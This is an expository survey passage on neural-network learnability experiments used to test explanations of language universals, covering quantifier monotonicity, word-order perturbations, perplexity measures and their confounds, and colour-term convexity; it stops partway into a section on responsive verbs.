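# Whether neural networks learn human-like languages more easily than arbitrary ones, and what this shows about human learning

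## Language universals, learning biases and the question put to neural networks

Human languages vary widely, but some easily invented systems appear in none of them. English has short words such as *some*, *most* and *few* for saying how many. No known language has a simple word meaning "at least 6 or at most 2", which would be true of two red dots, false of four and true of seven. Nor does any known language form negation by counting words, for example by placing *not* after the third word of every sentence. One long-standing explanation is that people would find such systems harder to learn, and that each generation of children shifts its language slightly towards what is easier. Since the late 2010s, researchers have tested this explanation on artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots. They train one network on a human-like system and an identical network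 on an invented one, then compare the learnability of the two systems, meaning how quickly and how well the networks learn each from the data.

### Universals and typology

A language universal is a property that all, or nearly all, known human languages share. Every known language has both consonants and vowels, for instance. The lack of a simple word for "at least 6 or at most 2" falls under a universal about meaning that Jon Barwise and Robin Cooper proposed in 1981. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) explains it with the words *many* and *few*. If many Amsterdammers ride a heavy bike to work, then many Amsterdammers ride a bike to work, because widening the group of riders can never make a sentence with *many* false. Narrowing the group can never make a sentence with *few* false. Linguists call such meanings monotone. Barwise and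 Cooper proposed that simple words of this type always have a monotone meaning, or one that joins two monotone meanings with "and", as "exactly three" joins "at least three" and "at most three". "At least 6 or at most 2" fits neither description, because adding riders one by one turns the sentence from true to false and back to true. The universal covers only simple words, so English speakers can still express this meaning with a seven-word phrase.

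Typology studies which linguistic patterns are common, rare or absent across languages. Most of the patterns it finds are tendencies with exceptions. Joseph Greenberg published a list of these patterns in 1963, based on 30 languages. Languages that put the verb before the object, like English, mostly have prepositions (*in the house*). Languages that put the object before the verb, like Japanese, mostly have postpositions, so the word for *in* follows the noun. Matthew Dryer refined these correlations in 1992 with a sample of 625 languages.

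Counts like these can overstate the evidence for a universal, because languages inherit features from common ancestors and borrow them from neighbours. Fifty related languages with the same word order may amount to little more than one observation. Verkerk, Shcherbakova and colleagues (2025), in *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses*, tested 191 proposed universals of the form "if a language has X, it has Y". Without correcting for ancestry and geography, they found support for 174. With the correction, they found support for 89, and 60 of those also passed a further test of whether the two features had tended to change together as languages evolved. Those that survived included 24 of the 65 universals that tie one word order to another, the type to which Greenberg's rule about prepositions belongs. Experimenters who take "human-like" patterns from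 the older lists may therefore be testing networks on regularities that do not exist.

### Attested, unattested, implausible, impossible

A system is attested if some known language has it and unattested if none does. Many languages died before anyone wrote them down, so an unattested system may once have been spoken. An implausible system goes against a strong tendency across languages, for example by putting verbs before objects but using postpositions instead of prepositions. Some attested languages do have mismatched orders of this kind. An impossible system is one that linguists believe people cannot acquire as a native language. Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction between implausible and impossible systems in *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, and give as a true universal that no language has rules that count past two positions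 in a sentence.

No one can directly observe that a language is impossible. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, suggest stipulating that every attested language is possible and starting with clear cases of impossible ones, such as languages with no predictable structure. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, point out that linguists have no agreed way to classify the many languages in between. Their paper places its own invented languages on a continuum, from English with its words in random order to English with a counting rule for verb endings.

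An adult may still be able to work out an "impossible" rule. In *Broca's Area and the Language Instinct*, Musso, Moro and colleagues (2003) taught German speakers real rules of Italian or Japanese and "unreal" rules that used the same vocabulary but broke the supposed principles of human grammar. Activity in Broca's area, a brain region involved in language, rose over time only for the real rules. But in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) note that the participants learned the unreal Italian about as accurately and about as fast as the real Italian.

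### Rival explanations of universals

Any learner that goes beyond its data needs a learning bias, or inductive bias, which makes it favour some generalisations over others that fit the same data. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example. From pairs like *The boy can dance* and *Can the boy dance?* a child could conclude that a question moves the first auxiliary verb (*can*, *is*) to the front, or that it moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules produce different questions from *The boy who is singing can dance*. Moving the first auxiliary produces *Is the boy who singing can dance?* Children do not seem to consider that rule seriously, although linguists have argued that the speech they hear does little to exclude it.

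The linguist Noam Chomsky concluded that children are born with biases specific to language, which he called Universal Grammar. One later version included a single switch for the order of a phrase's main word (its head) and the words that complete it. A child who sets the switch to put heads first gets both verbs before objects and prepositions before nouns, which is the correlation Greenberg found.

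A domain-general bias, one that affects many kinds of learning, could produce the same correlation. People seem to favour simple hypotheses in many areas of thought, and a grammar that puts every head on the same side presumably has a shorter description than one with a separate rule for each type of phrase. So we cannot tell from a system's rarity alone which kind of bias disfavours it.

Researchers also disagree about whether the biases are strict limits or matters of degree. Futrell and Mahowald describe a collection of soft preferences from several sources, some of them possibly innate and specific to language, rather than a fixed set of permitted grammars. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik raise a different objection to strict limits. Any limit on the possible hypotheses shortens a learner's search, so a shorter search cannot explain why languages have one particular universal rather than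 another.

Some explanations do not depend on learning. One is based on communication. A language with very few words is easy to store but vague, a language with a word for everything is precise but burdensome, and actual languages may be near the best available compromise. Another is based on history. Prepositions sometimes develop from verbs, as when a verb meaning *give* comes to mean *for*. If the verb already stood before its object, the new preposition will stand before its noun, and the correlation follows even if it is no easier to learn. Verkerk and colleagues found that languages tend to change towards the supported patterns repeatedly, and they credit cognitive and communicative pressures that all speakers share. This is evidence against explaining those 60 universals entirely by accidents of shared ancestry, but it does not distinguish pressure on learners from pressure on speakers.

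### Are common patterns easier for children?

In *Why Some Spatial Semantic Categories Are Harder to Learn than Others* (2009), the psychologist Dedre Gentner and the linguist Melissa Bowerman proposed the typological prevalence hypothesis. It holds that, other things being equal, the more often the world's languages divide up a domain in a given way, the more natural that way is for people and the easier it is for children to learn. They wanted to avoid circular reasoning, in which children are said to learn a category early because it is natural, and the only evidence that it is natural is that they learn it early.

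Their test compared English and Dutch. English uses *on* for a cookie on a plate, a mirror on a wall and a ribbon on a candle, and many unrelated languages group such scenes similarly. Dutch splits them among *op* (solid support), *aan* (hanging or attached at a point) and *om* (encircling). In a survey of more than 50 languages, only German, a close relative of Dutch, did something similar. Both English and Dutch use *in* for containment, a common category across languages. Gentner and Bowerman showed objects to ten children of each age from two to six in each language and asked where things were. Overall, English-speaking three- and four-year-olds produced the adult preposition 77% of the time and Dutch children 43%. The two groups did equally well on *in*, with 67% correct even at age two, so the Dutch children were probably not just behind in general. They were right on 73% of the *op*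 scenes but only 44% of the *aan* scenes, and when they chose a wrong preposition for an *aan* scene, it was nearly always *op*.

One objection is that three words are harder to learn than one. Gentner and Bowerman replied that Korean children learn three verbs for putting on clothes in the same period in which English-speaking children learn *put on*. This partly answers the objection, but a common three-way split of the same spatial scenes would have been a better control. Gentner and Bowerman also conceded that a category's frequency across languages is an imperfect index of how natural it is, since some language families, and their categories with them, spread for political reasons.

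Their study treats frequency as a sign of ease. To explain universals, researchers must instead measure ease independently and then show that it makes patterns frequent. Ease is hard to measure in people. Adults already speak a language, so a volunteer who meets *gleeb* where *every* would stand may expect it to behave like *every*. Raising a child on only an impossible language would be unethical. In Quanta Magazine's *Can AI Models Show Us How People Learn?*, the computational linguist Isabel Papadimitriou adds that "There's no animal model of language."

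### Neural networks as learners

A neural network consists of many simple units, each of which adds up the numbers it receives and passes on a result. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are nonsense. Training adjusts the weights over many repetitions, without anyone programming in the rule to be learned. Each time, the network receives an example and produces an answer, and an algorithm shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the answer less wrong.

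The two designs that matter most here are the recurrent network and the transformer. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates an internal summary at each step. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with extra controls over what the summary keeps and discards, so it can carry information across longer stretches. A transformer, the design behind current chatbots, calculates for each word how much every earlier word in view should count, instead of keeping a summary. It can therefore use a distant word as directly as a near one.

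A language model is a network that learns to predict text, usually the next word from the words before it, by assigning a probability to every candidate. Networks of different designs can do this. Training from scratch means starting from random weights, with no earlier exposure to any language. This is especially useful for studying universals because it rules out earlier exposure as the reason a network finds some systems easier to learn. A network already trained on a lot of English, for example, would find English-like systems easier.

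Neural networks can be trained on far more language than a child hears. Ziv and colleagues, assuming that a child hears about 30,000 words a day, estimate that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, was trained on the equivalent of 730 years of listening. At that rate, ten million words is about one year of listening, and researchers who want a closer comparison with children can use collections of roughly that size.

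### Opposite expectations

In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, an opinion essay published in the *New York Times* in March 2023, Chomsky, the linguist Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull argued that people have a universal grammar that limits the languages they can learn. Language models, they argued, have no such limit and "learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". If that is right, a model's success with English is no evidence about how a child learns it, because the model would have done as well with a language no child could acquire. This inference is separate from the empirical claim about what models can learn, and one could accept either without the other.

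The essay offered no data. Kallini and colleagues found that Chomsky and others who argued alongside him had cited only one experiment, in which Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers trained recurrent networks on distorted English in 2020. Kallini and colleagues then tested transformers, and their results went against the claim. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) nevertheless restated the claim in full.

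Other researchers, by contrast, hope that networks can stand in for human learners. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Cognitive Thermometers*, propose using them to measure how easy every conceivable meaning is to learn, and then checking whether the meanings that languages actually use are among the easier ones. Xu and colleagues reason that transformers have no bias specific to language, so if they still learn the common word orders more easily, people may favour those orders for domain-general reasons too. Ziv and colleagues, who are sceptical, call this kind of reasoning the Proxy View. On this view, a language model is not itself a theory of the human mind, but its performance indicates how well some other theory, with less built-in linguistic knowledge than Chomsky's, would do.

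To get from a network's training record to a conclusion about people, and from there to the world's languages, one needs several premises, and each can fail while the others hold:

- Researchers have a measure of learnability that gives a fair comparison between two different languages.
- Networks do learn the human-like systems more easily, and this holds for word meanings, for whole altered languages and for word order, whatever the source language or the size of the model.
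- The difference comes from the property under test. Rewriting millions of English sentences by rule also introduces errors and moves related words apart, and either could slow a network down.
- What is easy for a network is also easy for a person. This is the linking assumption. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik conjecture that all sufficiently general learners rank meanings in the same order of difficulty, and they grant that the conjecture is false unless one restricts it to natural enough sets of meanings.
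- Over many generations languages drift towards what their learners find easy, strongly enough for the effect to show through the demands of communication and the accidents of history.

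## How researchers measure how easily a network learns a language

A fair comparison needs two systems that differ as little as possible apart from the property being tested. In 2019 Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik set up such comparisons for word meanings, pairing, for example, "at least 4", which is monotone, with "at least 6 or at most 2", which is not. Their program generated scenes of up to 20 objects and recorded for each object whether it was, say, a dot and whether it was red. An LSTM read a scene one object at a time, together with a label for one of two invented words, and estimated the probability that a sentence like "Gleeb of the dots are red" was true. Some quantifiers, such as *all*, are rarely true of a random scene, so a network could score well on them by always answering "false". To prevent this, the researchers discarded examples until each word was true as often as it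 was false. They trained on 70% of the examples and tested on the other 30%.

They also repeated the training 30 times, because a network's progress depends partly on the random seed, a number that fixes the starting weights and usually the order of the examples. If two systems differ by less than two seeds do on the same system, the difference is little evidence that one is easier to learn. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a final error of 0.83 for a model trained on natural language and 1.81 for one trained on reversed sentences, but from a single run of each. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, though one run gives no estimate of how much results vary between seeds.

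To compare how easily a network learns different whole languages, Kallini and colleagues started from BabyLM, a collection of about 100 million English words meant to approximate what a child encounters. They made altered versions of this corpus by applying a rule, called a perturbation, to every sentence. They then trained a small version of GPT-2 from scratch on each altered corpus and on a control corpus, using five random seeds per language. Each network trained for 3,000 steps, adjusting its weights once per step after processing a batch of text. At intervals, they tested each network on 10,000 unseen sentences altered by the same rule as its training text. Plotting the scores against training steps gives a learning curve for each language.

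### Invented grammars and altered corpora

Researchers can build the data by writing a small grammar and generating sentences from it. In *Examining the Inductive Bias of Neural Language Models with Artificial Languages*, White and Cotterell (2021) used invented words such as *povify* and *fusbenders* and a grammar with six switches. Each switch reverses the order of one type of construction, for example whether the object comes before or after the verb, which gives 2^6 = 64 possible languages. They generated 100,000 sentences and rewrote them in all 64 orders, so every sentence had a counterpart with the same content in every language. They split the sentences into ten sets and trained a separate network on each set. Any consistent difference in how easily networks learn two of these languages must come from the switches.

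This control makes the language less realistic. The grammar has a small vocabulary, covers few constructions, and uses probabilities that White and Cotterell chose by hand. Xu and colleagues object that such corpora greatly simplify the learner's problem, since real text contains many constructions and statistical patterns that no one can write into a grammar.

Researchers can also alter real text by rule. A program can reverse a sentence without any information about grammar, but to move every object in front of its verb, it first has to find the verbs and objects. Researchers do this with a parser, a program that labels the grammatical structure of a sentence, and parsers make mistakes. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues had data for twelve languages, but they report in *Anything Goes?* (2025) that their parser was accurate enough for reordering words inside noun phrases in only four.

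Xu and colleagues checked their program's accuracy by listing by hand the phrases that should have changed places in a sample of sentences and comparing this list with the program's swaps. For English verbs and objects, 74% of the program's swaps were correct (its precision), and it made 73% of the swaps it should have made (its recall). For forms of *be* and what follows them, the figures were only 59% and 54%, though many of the errors were small. In a sentence about a man who was active in a student organisation, the program moved *was* only one word to the right, when the rule required it to go to the end of the sentence. The altered sentences averaged above 4 on a five-point scale of validity, but the researchers did the rating themselves, and only one of them judged each sentence.

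An altered corpus therefore breaks its own rules more often than the original breaks the rules of English, and a network might learn it more slowly for that reason alone. Xu and colleagues concede that this could explain part or even all of their results. But most of the altered languages ended up about as predictable as the originals, which would be unlikely if they were very noisy. The English verb-object version, one of the noisier ones, was an exception.

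Altered corpora can also favour the source language. White and Cotterell criticise an earlier experiment that changed the order of subject, verb and object in English but kept the order inside smaller phrases. These two kinds of order tend to be related across languages, so the unchanged phrases may have given the original English order an advantage. Xu and colleagues respond to this type of problem by giving English some Japanese-like orders and Japanese some English-like ones.

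### The measures

The simplest measure is the number of training steps the network needs to reach a set accuracy on unseen examples. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik set the threshold at 95% and required the network to stay above it, so that one lucky test did not count. Researchers can instead fix the training time and compare accuracy at the end, as Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik did for systems of colour terms.

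Both measures ignore most of the learning curve. An alternative is the area under the loss curve, which is the sum of the loss over a fixed period of training. The loss is the error that training is meant to reduce. For a true-or-false task it is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct answer. It is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when the network gives both answers equal probability, and it grows without limit as p approaches 0. The area is smaller for a system that the network learns faster or better.

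For language models the main measure is perplexity. A model predicts text token by token, where tokens are words or pieces of words. If it gave probability p to the token that actually comes next, the surprisal of that token is −log₂ p, measured in bits, so a token with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. For a text of N tokens w₁, w₂ and so on, the average surprisal S and the perplexity are

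S = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(wᵢ | all earlier tokens)

perplexity = 2^S

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, which average 2 bits, so the perplexity is 2², or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Kallini and colleagues calculate a perplexity for each sentence and take the geometric mean, so short sentences count as much as long ones.

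Perplexity is averaged over every token in the text, so a rule that affects few tokens barely changes it. If a rule applies to one token in 50 and adds one bit of surprisal each time, the average surprisal rises by 0.02 bits and the perplexity by about 1.4%. Tests on minimal pairs, two sentences that differ only in the property under study, are more sensitive. The best known is BLiMP, a set of 67 tests of English grammar. Its score is the share of pairs for which the model gives the grammatical sentence, such as *The cats sleep*, a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, such as *The cats sleeps*, so guessing scores 50%. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) compares the perplexities of the two sentences instead. The two methods agree when the sentences have the same number of tokens. Otherwise, total probability tends to favour the shorter sentence,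 because each extra token lowers the total.

Researchers who train a network on an altered language have to alter the test as well. Xu and colleagues applied their swaps to BLiMP, so that they tested each network in the language it was trained on. Yang and colleagues compared each original sentence with its reordered version and recorded how often a network preferred the order it was trained on. They then subtracted the altered-language network's score from the real-language network's. If the real-language network preferred its own order in 95% of pairs and the altered-language network did so in 90%, the result would be +0.05, in favour of the real language.

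### Speed and final performance

*Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (2026) separates learning success, the lowest perplexity a network reaches, from learning speed. The two measures can give different results because a learning bias matters most early on, when the network has seen little data and many rules still fit. After millions of sentences, few rules fit besides the true one, and a sufficiently flexible network may reach it whatever its bias. In that case, a language the bias disfavours takes longer to learn but reaches the same perplexity. The ranking of two languages can also reverse during training, since a language with rigid but unusual rules may be slow to learn yet very predictable once learned.

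Xu and colleagues compared perplexity for ten altered languages, five based on English and five on Japanese. At the end of training, only one was significantly harder than its original. When they included the scores from all 12 passes through the data, all five English-based languages were significantly harder, but none of the Japanese-based ones were. The second test probably makes the differences look more certain than they are, because it treats 12 scores from one network as separate observations although each depends heavily on the one before.

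The right measure depends on the claim being tested. People might eventually learn an implausible language, so Xu and colleagues look at how fast networks learn as well as how well they perform in the end. Final performance is more directly relevant to the claim that a language is impossible to acquire, but it depends on when the researchers stop training. Yang and colleagues trained on about 10 million words and stopped after 1,200 steps to avoid overfitting, where a network starts to memorise its training sentences. If a network's error is still falling at that point, its final score partly reflects how fast it learns.

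Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, combine the two by averaging the gap between the curves:

mean error = (1/N) Σ (Bᵢ − Mᵢ)

Here Bᵢ is the perplexity of the network trained on the original language at the i-th of N tests, and Mᵢ is the perplexity of the network trained on the altered one. A positive result means the altered language was easier. One drawback is that a gap in the first few tests can outweigh a smaller, lasting gap in the opposite direction, because perplexity starts very high when an untrained network spreads its probability over a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

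### When one language is simply less predictable

Even a perfect learner has a perplexity above 1, because nobody can fully predict what people will say. The entropy of a language is the lowest average surprisal any learner could reach. Two languages with different entropies will have different perplexities even if the network has learned both completely.

Suppose a language allows two word orders, and speakers choose between them at random, each half the time. A second language is identical except that it allows only one of the orders. Sentences in both have 10 words, and each word is one token. Even a network that has fully learned the first language cannot predict which order a sentence will use, which adds log₂ 2 = 1 bit per sentence, or 0.1 bits per word, to its loss. Its perplexity is therefore 2^0.1, or about 1.07, times as high as for the second language. If perplexity is 50 for the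 fixed-order language, it is about 53.6 for the free-order one. Further training would not close this gap, and a researcher would be wrong to read it as a difference in learnability.

Random shuffling can have a much larger effect. Ten different words have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, so a random order can add up to 21.8 bits to a sentence and multiply perplexity by as much as 4.5. The confound can also lower perplexity. When Yang and colleagues put all noun phrases into one fixed order, they removed variation that exists in real languages, and perplexity fell, even when the fixed order was the usual English one.

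*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) objects that the impossible languages that networks find hard "are simply more complex (or random)". Researchers can deal with the randomness by shuffling words consistently. In *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) drew one rearrangement for each sentence length from 1 to 80 words and applied it to every sentence of that length. Anyone with the list of 80 rearrangements could restore the original text, so the entropy hardly changes. Consistent shuffling does not remove the complexity, because an arbitrary list is still a complicated rule. The rule is especially hard for a model that reads from left to right, because the model cannot know how long a sentence will be when the sentence starts.

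### Controls

Some perturbations add symbols to the text. Kallini and colleagues reversed part of each sentence from a randomly placed marker onwards. Because the marker's position is itself unpredictable, their control language has the same marker in the same place but nothing reversed. For rules that put a verb's ending four words too late, the control has the ending directly after the verb. They removed sentences in which the verb was too close to the end for this shift from every version, including the control, so that all versions contained the same sentences.

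Comparing perplexity across languages requires texts with similar content. If the English text is about football and the Finnish text is about law, a difference in perplexity may reflect the topics. Parallel corpora avoid this problem because they contain the same sentences in translation. Yang and colleagues drew theirs from sources including film subtitles, TED talks and the Bible, while Mayer Martins and colleagues used speeches from the European Parliament. Ziv and colleagues used Wikipedia articles in nine languages that are not translations of one another. This does not affect their comparison of Italian with altered Italian, but it weakens comparisons between languages such as Italian and Danish.

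Perplexity also depends on the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. Suppose two languages each express the same sentence with a total surprisal of 20 bits. If one language's tokeniser divides it into 5 tokens, the average is 4 bits and the perplexity is 16. If the other's divides it into 10, the average is 2 bits and the perplexity is 4. Researchers usually give every language a tokeniser with the same vocabulary size, such as 16,000 tokens for Mayer Martins and colleagues and 50,257 for Ziv and colleagues. This only reduces the problem, since languages with long, complex words still tend to need more tokens per word. Researchers can also measure surprisal per character, as Xu and colleagues did for Japanese. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) concludes that entropy gaps between languages mostly reflect choices like these about how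 to represent text.

Results also depend on whether researchers shuffle tokens or whole words. A tokeniser may split the Czech verb *maluje* ("paints") into *ma* and *luje*, so shuffling tokens breaks up words as well as sentences. Mayer Martins and colleagues found that shuffling tokens raised surprisal more than shuffling whole words, especially in languages with many tokens per word, such as Czech and Finnish.

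The original and altered texts should also be prepared in the same way. Xu and colleagues removed punctuation and lowercased the English text to help the parser. They therefore trained one network on the untouched text and another on text that was prepared but not reordered. The untouched text was only slightly easier to learn, and they compared the altered languages with the prepared version.

Another difficulty is that the results may depend on the training settings. Ziv and colleagues acknowledge this about their own settings, which differ from those of Kallini and colleagues in several ways, but they argue that a sound measure of learnability should not depend on such details. Kallini and colleagues tried three lengths of warm-up, the period at the start of training when the weight adjustments gradually get larger, and the ranking of their languages stayed the same. That check does not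 cover the other differences between the two studies, which include the tokeniser and the amount of text.

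## Quantifiers, colour terms and verbs

Word meanings suit these experiments because researchers can define them exactly and generate as many examples as a network needs. Most experiments on word meanings test the hypothesis that universals about them arise because meanings that obey the universals are easier to learn than those that don't, which Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik call the ease-of-learning hypothesis. The experiments test only the claim about learning, not the further premise that languages tend to have single words for easy meanings and use phrases for harder ones.

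Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2019), in *Learnability and semantic universals*, looked for a model learner for which meanings that obey a universal are easier to learn, which nobody had yet produced. They used three universals about quantifiers, the meanings of words like *some* and *most*, and succeeded for two of them.

### Monotonicity

A quantifier relates two sets. In "Most of the dots are red", set A contains the dots and set B contains the red things. A quantifier Q is upward monotone, as *many* is, if a true sentence always stays true when B gains members:

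if Q(A, B) is true and B ⊆ B′, then Q(A, B′) is true.

With a downward monotone quantifier such as *few*, a true sentence always stays true when B loses members.

If someone paints ten white dots red one at a time, "at least 4 of the dots are red" changes its truth value once, at the fourth dot, and so does "at most 3". "At least 6 or at most 2" changes twice, at the third dot and at the sixth, so it is not monotone.

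The LSTM in the 2019 experiments received each object in a scene as a row of numbers, with no pictures or English words. The first four numbers gave the object's kind: 1 0 0 0 for a red dot, 0 1 0 0 for a dot of another colour, 0 0 1 0 for a red thing that is not a dot, and 0 0 0 1 for anything else. Two more numbers indicated which of two invented words the network had to judge. The network was small, with two layers of 12 units each, and nothing in its design obviously favoured monotone meanings.

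Each network learned both words at once, so the researchers could compare how soon it reached the 95% threshold for each. Over the 30 runs, the networks learned "at least 4" reliably sooner than "at least 6 or at most 2", although they learned both in the end. The published t-statistic of 9.4 implies that the average lead was about 1.7 times its standard deviation across runs. When "at most 3" replaced "at least 4", the average lead was about 2.8 times its standard deviation.

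These effects are large, but the statistics account only for the randomness of training. Another run with the same two words would very probably give the same result, but another pair of words might not. The words also differ in more than monotonicity. To judge "at least 6 or at most 2", a network has to count to six and track two boundaries, whereas "at least 4" has one boundary, at four. Either difference could slow learning, and both experiments used the same non-monotone word.

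Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik discuss two other objections. One is that no language seems to have a simple word for "at most 3" either, so the easier word in that experiment is not one that languages use. They reply that the hypothesis only limits what simple words can mean and does not predict that every easy meaning gets a word. The English *few* also comes close to meaning "at most" some number that depends on the context. The other objection is that children mostly hear true sentences, while half of the network's examples were false. They accept that this is unrealistic but defend the experiment as a proof of concept, and they expect that whatever makes monotone meanings easier for this learner will make them easier for others.

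### Quantity

The quantity universal holds that simple quantifiers depend only on numbers. Whether "Most of the dots are red" is true can depend only on four totals: the numbers of red dots, other dots, other red things, and things that are neither. It does not matter which dots are red or how they are arranged. If two scenes agree on all four totals, a quantitative quantifier is true in both or false in both.

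"The first three people in the queue are tall" fails this test because it can become false when people change places, whereas "At least three people in the queue are tall" passes. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik treat the English word *first* as an adjective, as in *the first house*, and not as a quantifier. The universal also excludes a simple word meaning "all except the engineers", since the truth of a sentence using it would depend on who the engineers are.

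The researchers gave the network one object at a time to test this universal, because a network that received only the four totals could not represent "the first 3". They compared "at least 3" with "the first 3" in the same way as before and excluded one run in which the network did not reach the threshold for both words in time. In the other 29 runs, the networks learned "at least 3" sooner, by an average of about 1.4 standard deviations.

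Forgetting is unlikely to explain the result. An LSTM can lose information from the start of a long sequence, which is the part that matters for "the first 3". After a reviewer pointed this out, the researchers repeated the comparison with "the last 3", which depends much less on memory, and the gap grew to nearly five standard deviations. Many networks never held 95% accuracy on "the last 3", so the researchers had to lower the threshold to 93%. Any rule about order may still be harder to learn than a simple count because the network has to track more, in which case complexity would explain both the universal and the difficulty.

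### Many quantifiers at once

To show that monotone meanings are easier to learn in general, researchers need many quantifiers, not a few hand-picked pairs, and a measure of how monotone each one is. Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2021) supplied a measure in *Monotone Quantifiers Emerge via Iterated Learning* and used it to follow a meaning through simulated generations of learners. The measure starts from a quantifier's minimal monotone extension, roughly the closest monotone quantifier that is true wherever the original is true. For "between 3 and 5" this is "at least 3". The degree of monotonicity is the share of the uncertainty about whether the original is true that disappears once we know whether the extension is true.

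Suppose a scene contains between zero and seven red dots, with all eight numbers equally likely. "Between 3 and 5" is true in three of the eight cases, which leaves 0.95 bits of uncertainty about it. If we learn that "at least 3" is false, "between 3 and 5" must be false too. If we learn that "at least 3" is true, five cases remain, and "between 3 and 5" is true in three of them. On average, 0.61 bits of uncertainty are left. The extension has removed 0.35 of the 0.95 bits, so the degree is about 0.36. For "an even number of", counting zero as even, the only upward monotone extension is true in every scene. Knowing that it is true tells us nothing, and the degree is 0. An upward monotone quantifier is its own extension and scores 1. (The 2026 book by Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik gives "some" a degree of 0.75, but "some" is upward monotone and must score 1 by the book's own definition.)

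Haberland and Steinert-Threlkeld applied the measure in *Quantifiers That Are More Monotone Are Easier to Learn* (2025). They wrote a grammar that builds formulas from set operations and logical connectives, and used it to generate a wide range of quantifiers, most of which no language has a word for. They trained networks on each one and measured the area under the loss curve. More monotone quantifiers tended to have smaller areas, meaning they were easier to learn. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik describe monotonicity and ease of learning as "well correlated" but give no coefficient, so it is hard to say how many quantifiers were exceptions. They report that LSTMs and transformers ranked the quantifiers in largely the same order, which is evidence that the 2019 result did not depend on using networks that read a scene one object at a time. In a later analysis, ease of learning also predicted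 monotonicity better than the length of a quantifier's shortest formula did.

"Between 3 and 5" is not monotone, but Barwise and Cooper's universal allows it, as it allows "exactly three". Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik report that, in the larger sample, quantifiers of this type were harder for networks to learn than monotone ones but easier than those with a lower degree of monotonicity. If ease of learning shapes vocabularies, such words should exist but be less favoured than monotone ones. A possible example is the Polish word *kilka*, which dictionaries usually gloss as "between three and nine". But nobody seems to have tested whether the upper limit is part of its meaning or something listeners infer.

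### Convexity and colour terms

Monotonicity applies only to meanings that can be ordered by "more" and "less". Convexity is a more general property. A category is convex if, whenever it contains two items, it also contains everything between them. "Between 3 and 5" is convex, but "at least 6 or at most 2" is not, because it includes 2 and 6 but not the numbers between them. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed in 2000 that all word meanings are convex in domains with a clear notion of betweenness.

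Colour scientists designed a three-dimensional space called CIELab in which the distance between two points matches how different the colours look to people. A colour term such as *green* is convex if every shade on the straight line between any two green shades in this space is also green. Gerhard Jäger found in 2010 that colour terms in a large survey of the world's languages are mostly convex.

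Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, in *Ease of Learning Explains Semantic Universals*, tested whether convexity also makes colour terms easier for a network. They generated many artificial vocabularies, each of which divided CIELab space into seven colour categories. Some had compact categories, while others had categories with holes, spikes or scattered pieces. They then measured how convex each category X was:

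degree of convexity of X = |X| / |convex hull of X|

A colour term's degree of convexity is the number of shades it covers divided by the number in its convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them all. For example, if ten shades in a row are numbered 1 to 10, the hull of a term that covers shades 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10 is the whole row, so its degree of convexity is 5/10, or 0.5. A term that covers shades 1 to 5 has a degree of 1. The score for a whole vocabulary is a weighted average over its seven terms.

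This experiment used feed-forward networks, which take in the whole input at once instead of reading it in sequence. Each network received the coordinates of a colour and had to name its category. After a fixed amount of training, the networks were more accurate on unseen colours when the vocabulary was more convex.

Vocabularies that differ in convexity also differ in other geometrical properties. The researchers measured several of these, and convexity predicted accuracy better than the others. The most important control was for linear separability, meaning whether flat boundaries are enough to keep the categories apart. A flat plane can always divide two convex regions that do not overlap. Each unit in a network adds up weighted inputs, which makes flat boundaries easy for it to form, and this alone might have explained the result. But the relation between convexity and accuracy held after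 the researchers controlled for separability.

However, CIELab coordinates already place colours that look alike to people close together, so human colour vision is built into the input. A network trained on the same colours in coordinates that scattered similar shades might not favour the same categories. The experiment therefore supports a joint explanation, in which human perception determines which colours are close together and a general learning bias favours categories made of nearby colours.

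Convexity is also a weak requirement. If colour space were divided into seven parallel slabs, every category would be convex, but the categories would look nothing like the colour terms of English. According to Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, Igor Douven's *The Learnability of Natural Concepts* (2025) compares colour systems that are all convex and identifies further features that distinguish natural systems from unnatural ones and are associated with differences in how easily they are learned. This suggests that the bias extends beyond convexity.

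### Verbs that take statements and questions

Colours and quantities both have a geometry that might suit networks, but verbs like *know* provide a test that has little to do with shape or number. Linguists call these verbs responsive because they combine with both statements (*Ann knows that Bo won*) and questions (*Ann knows who won*).

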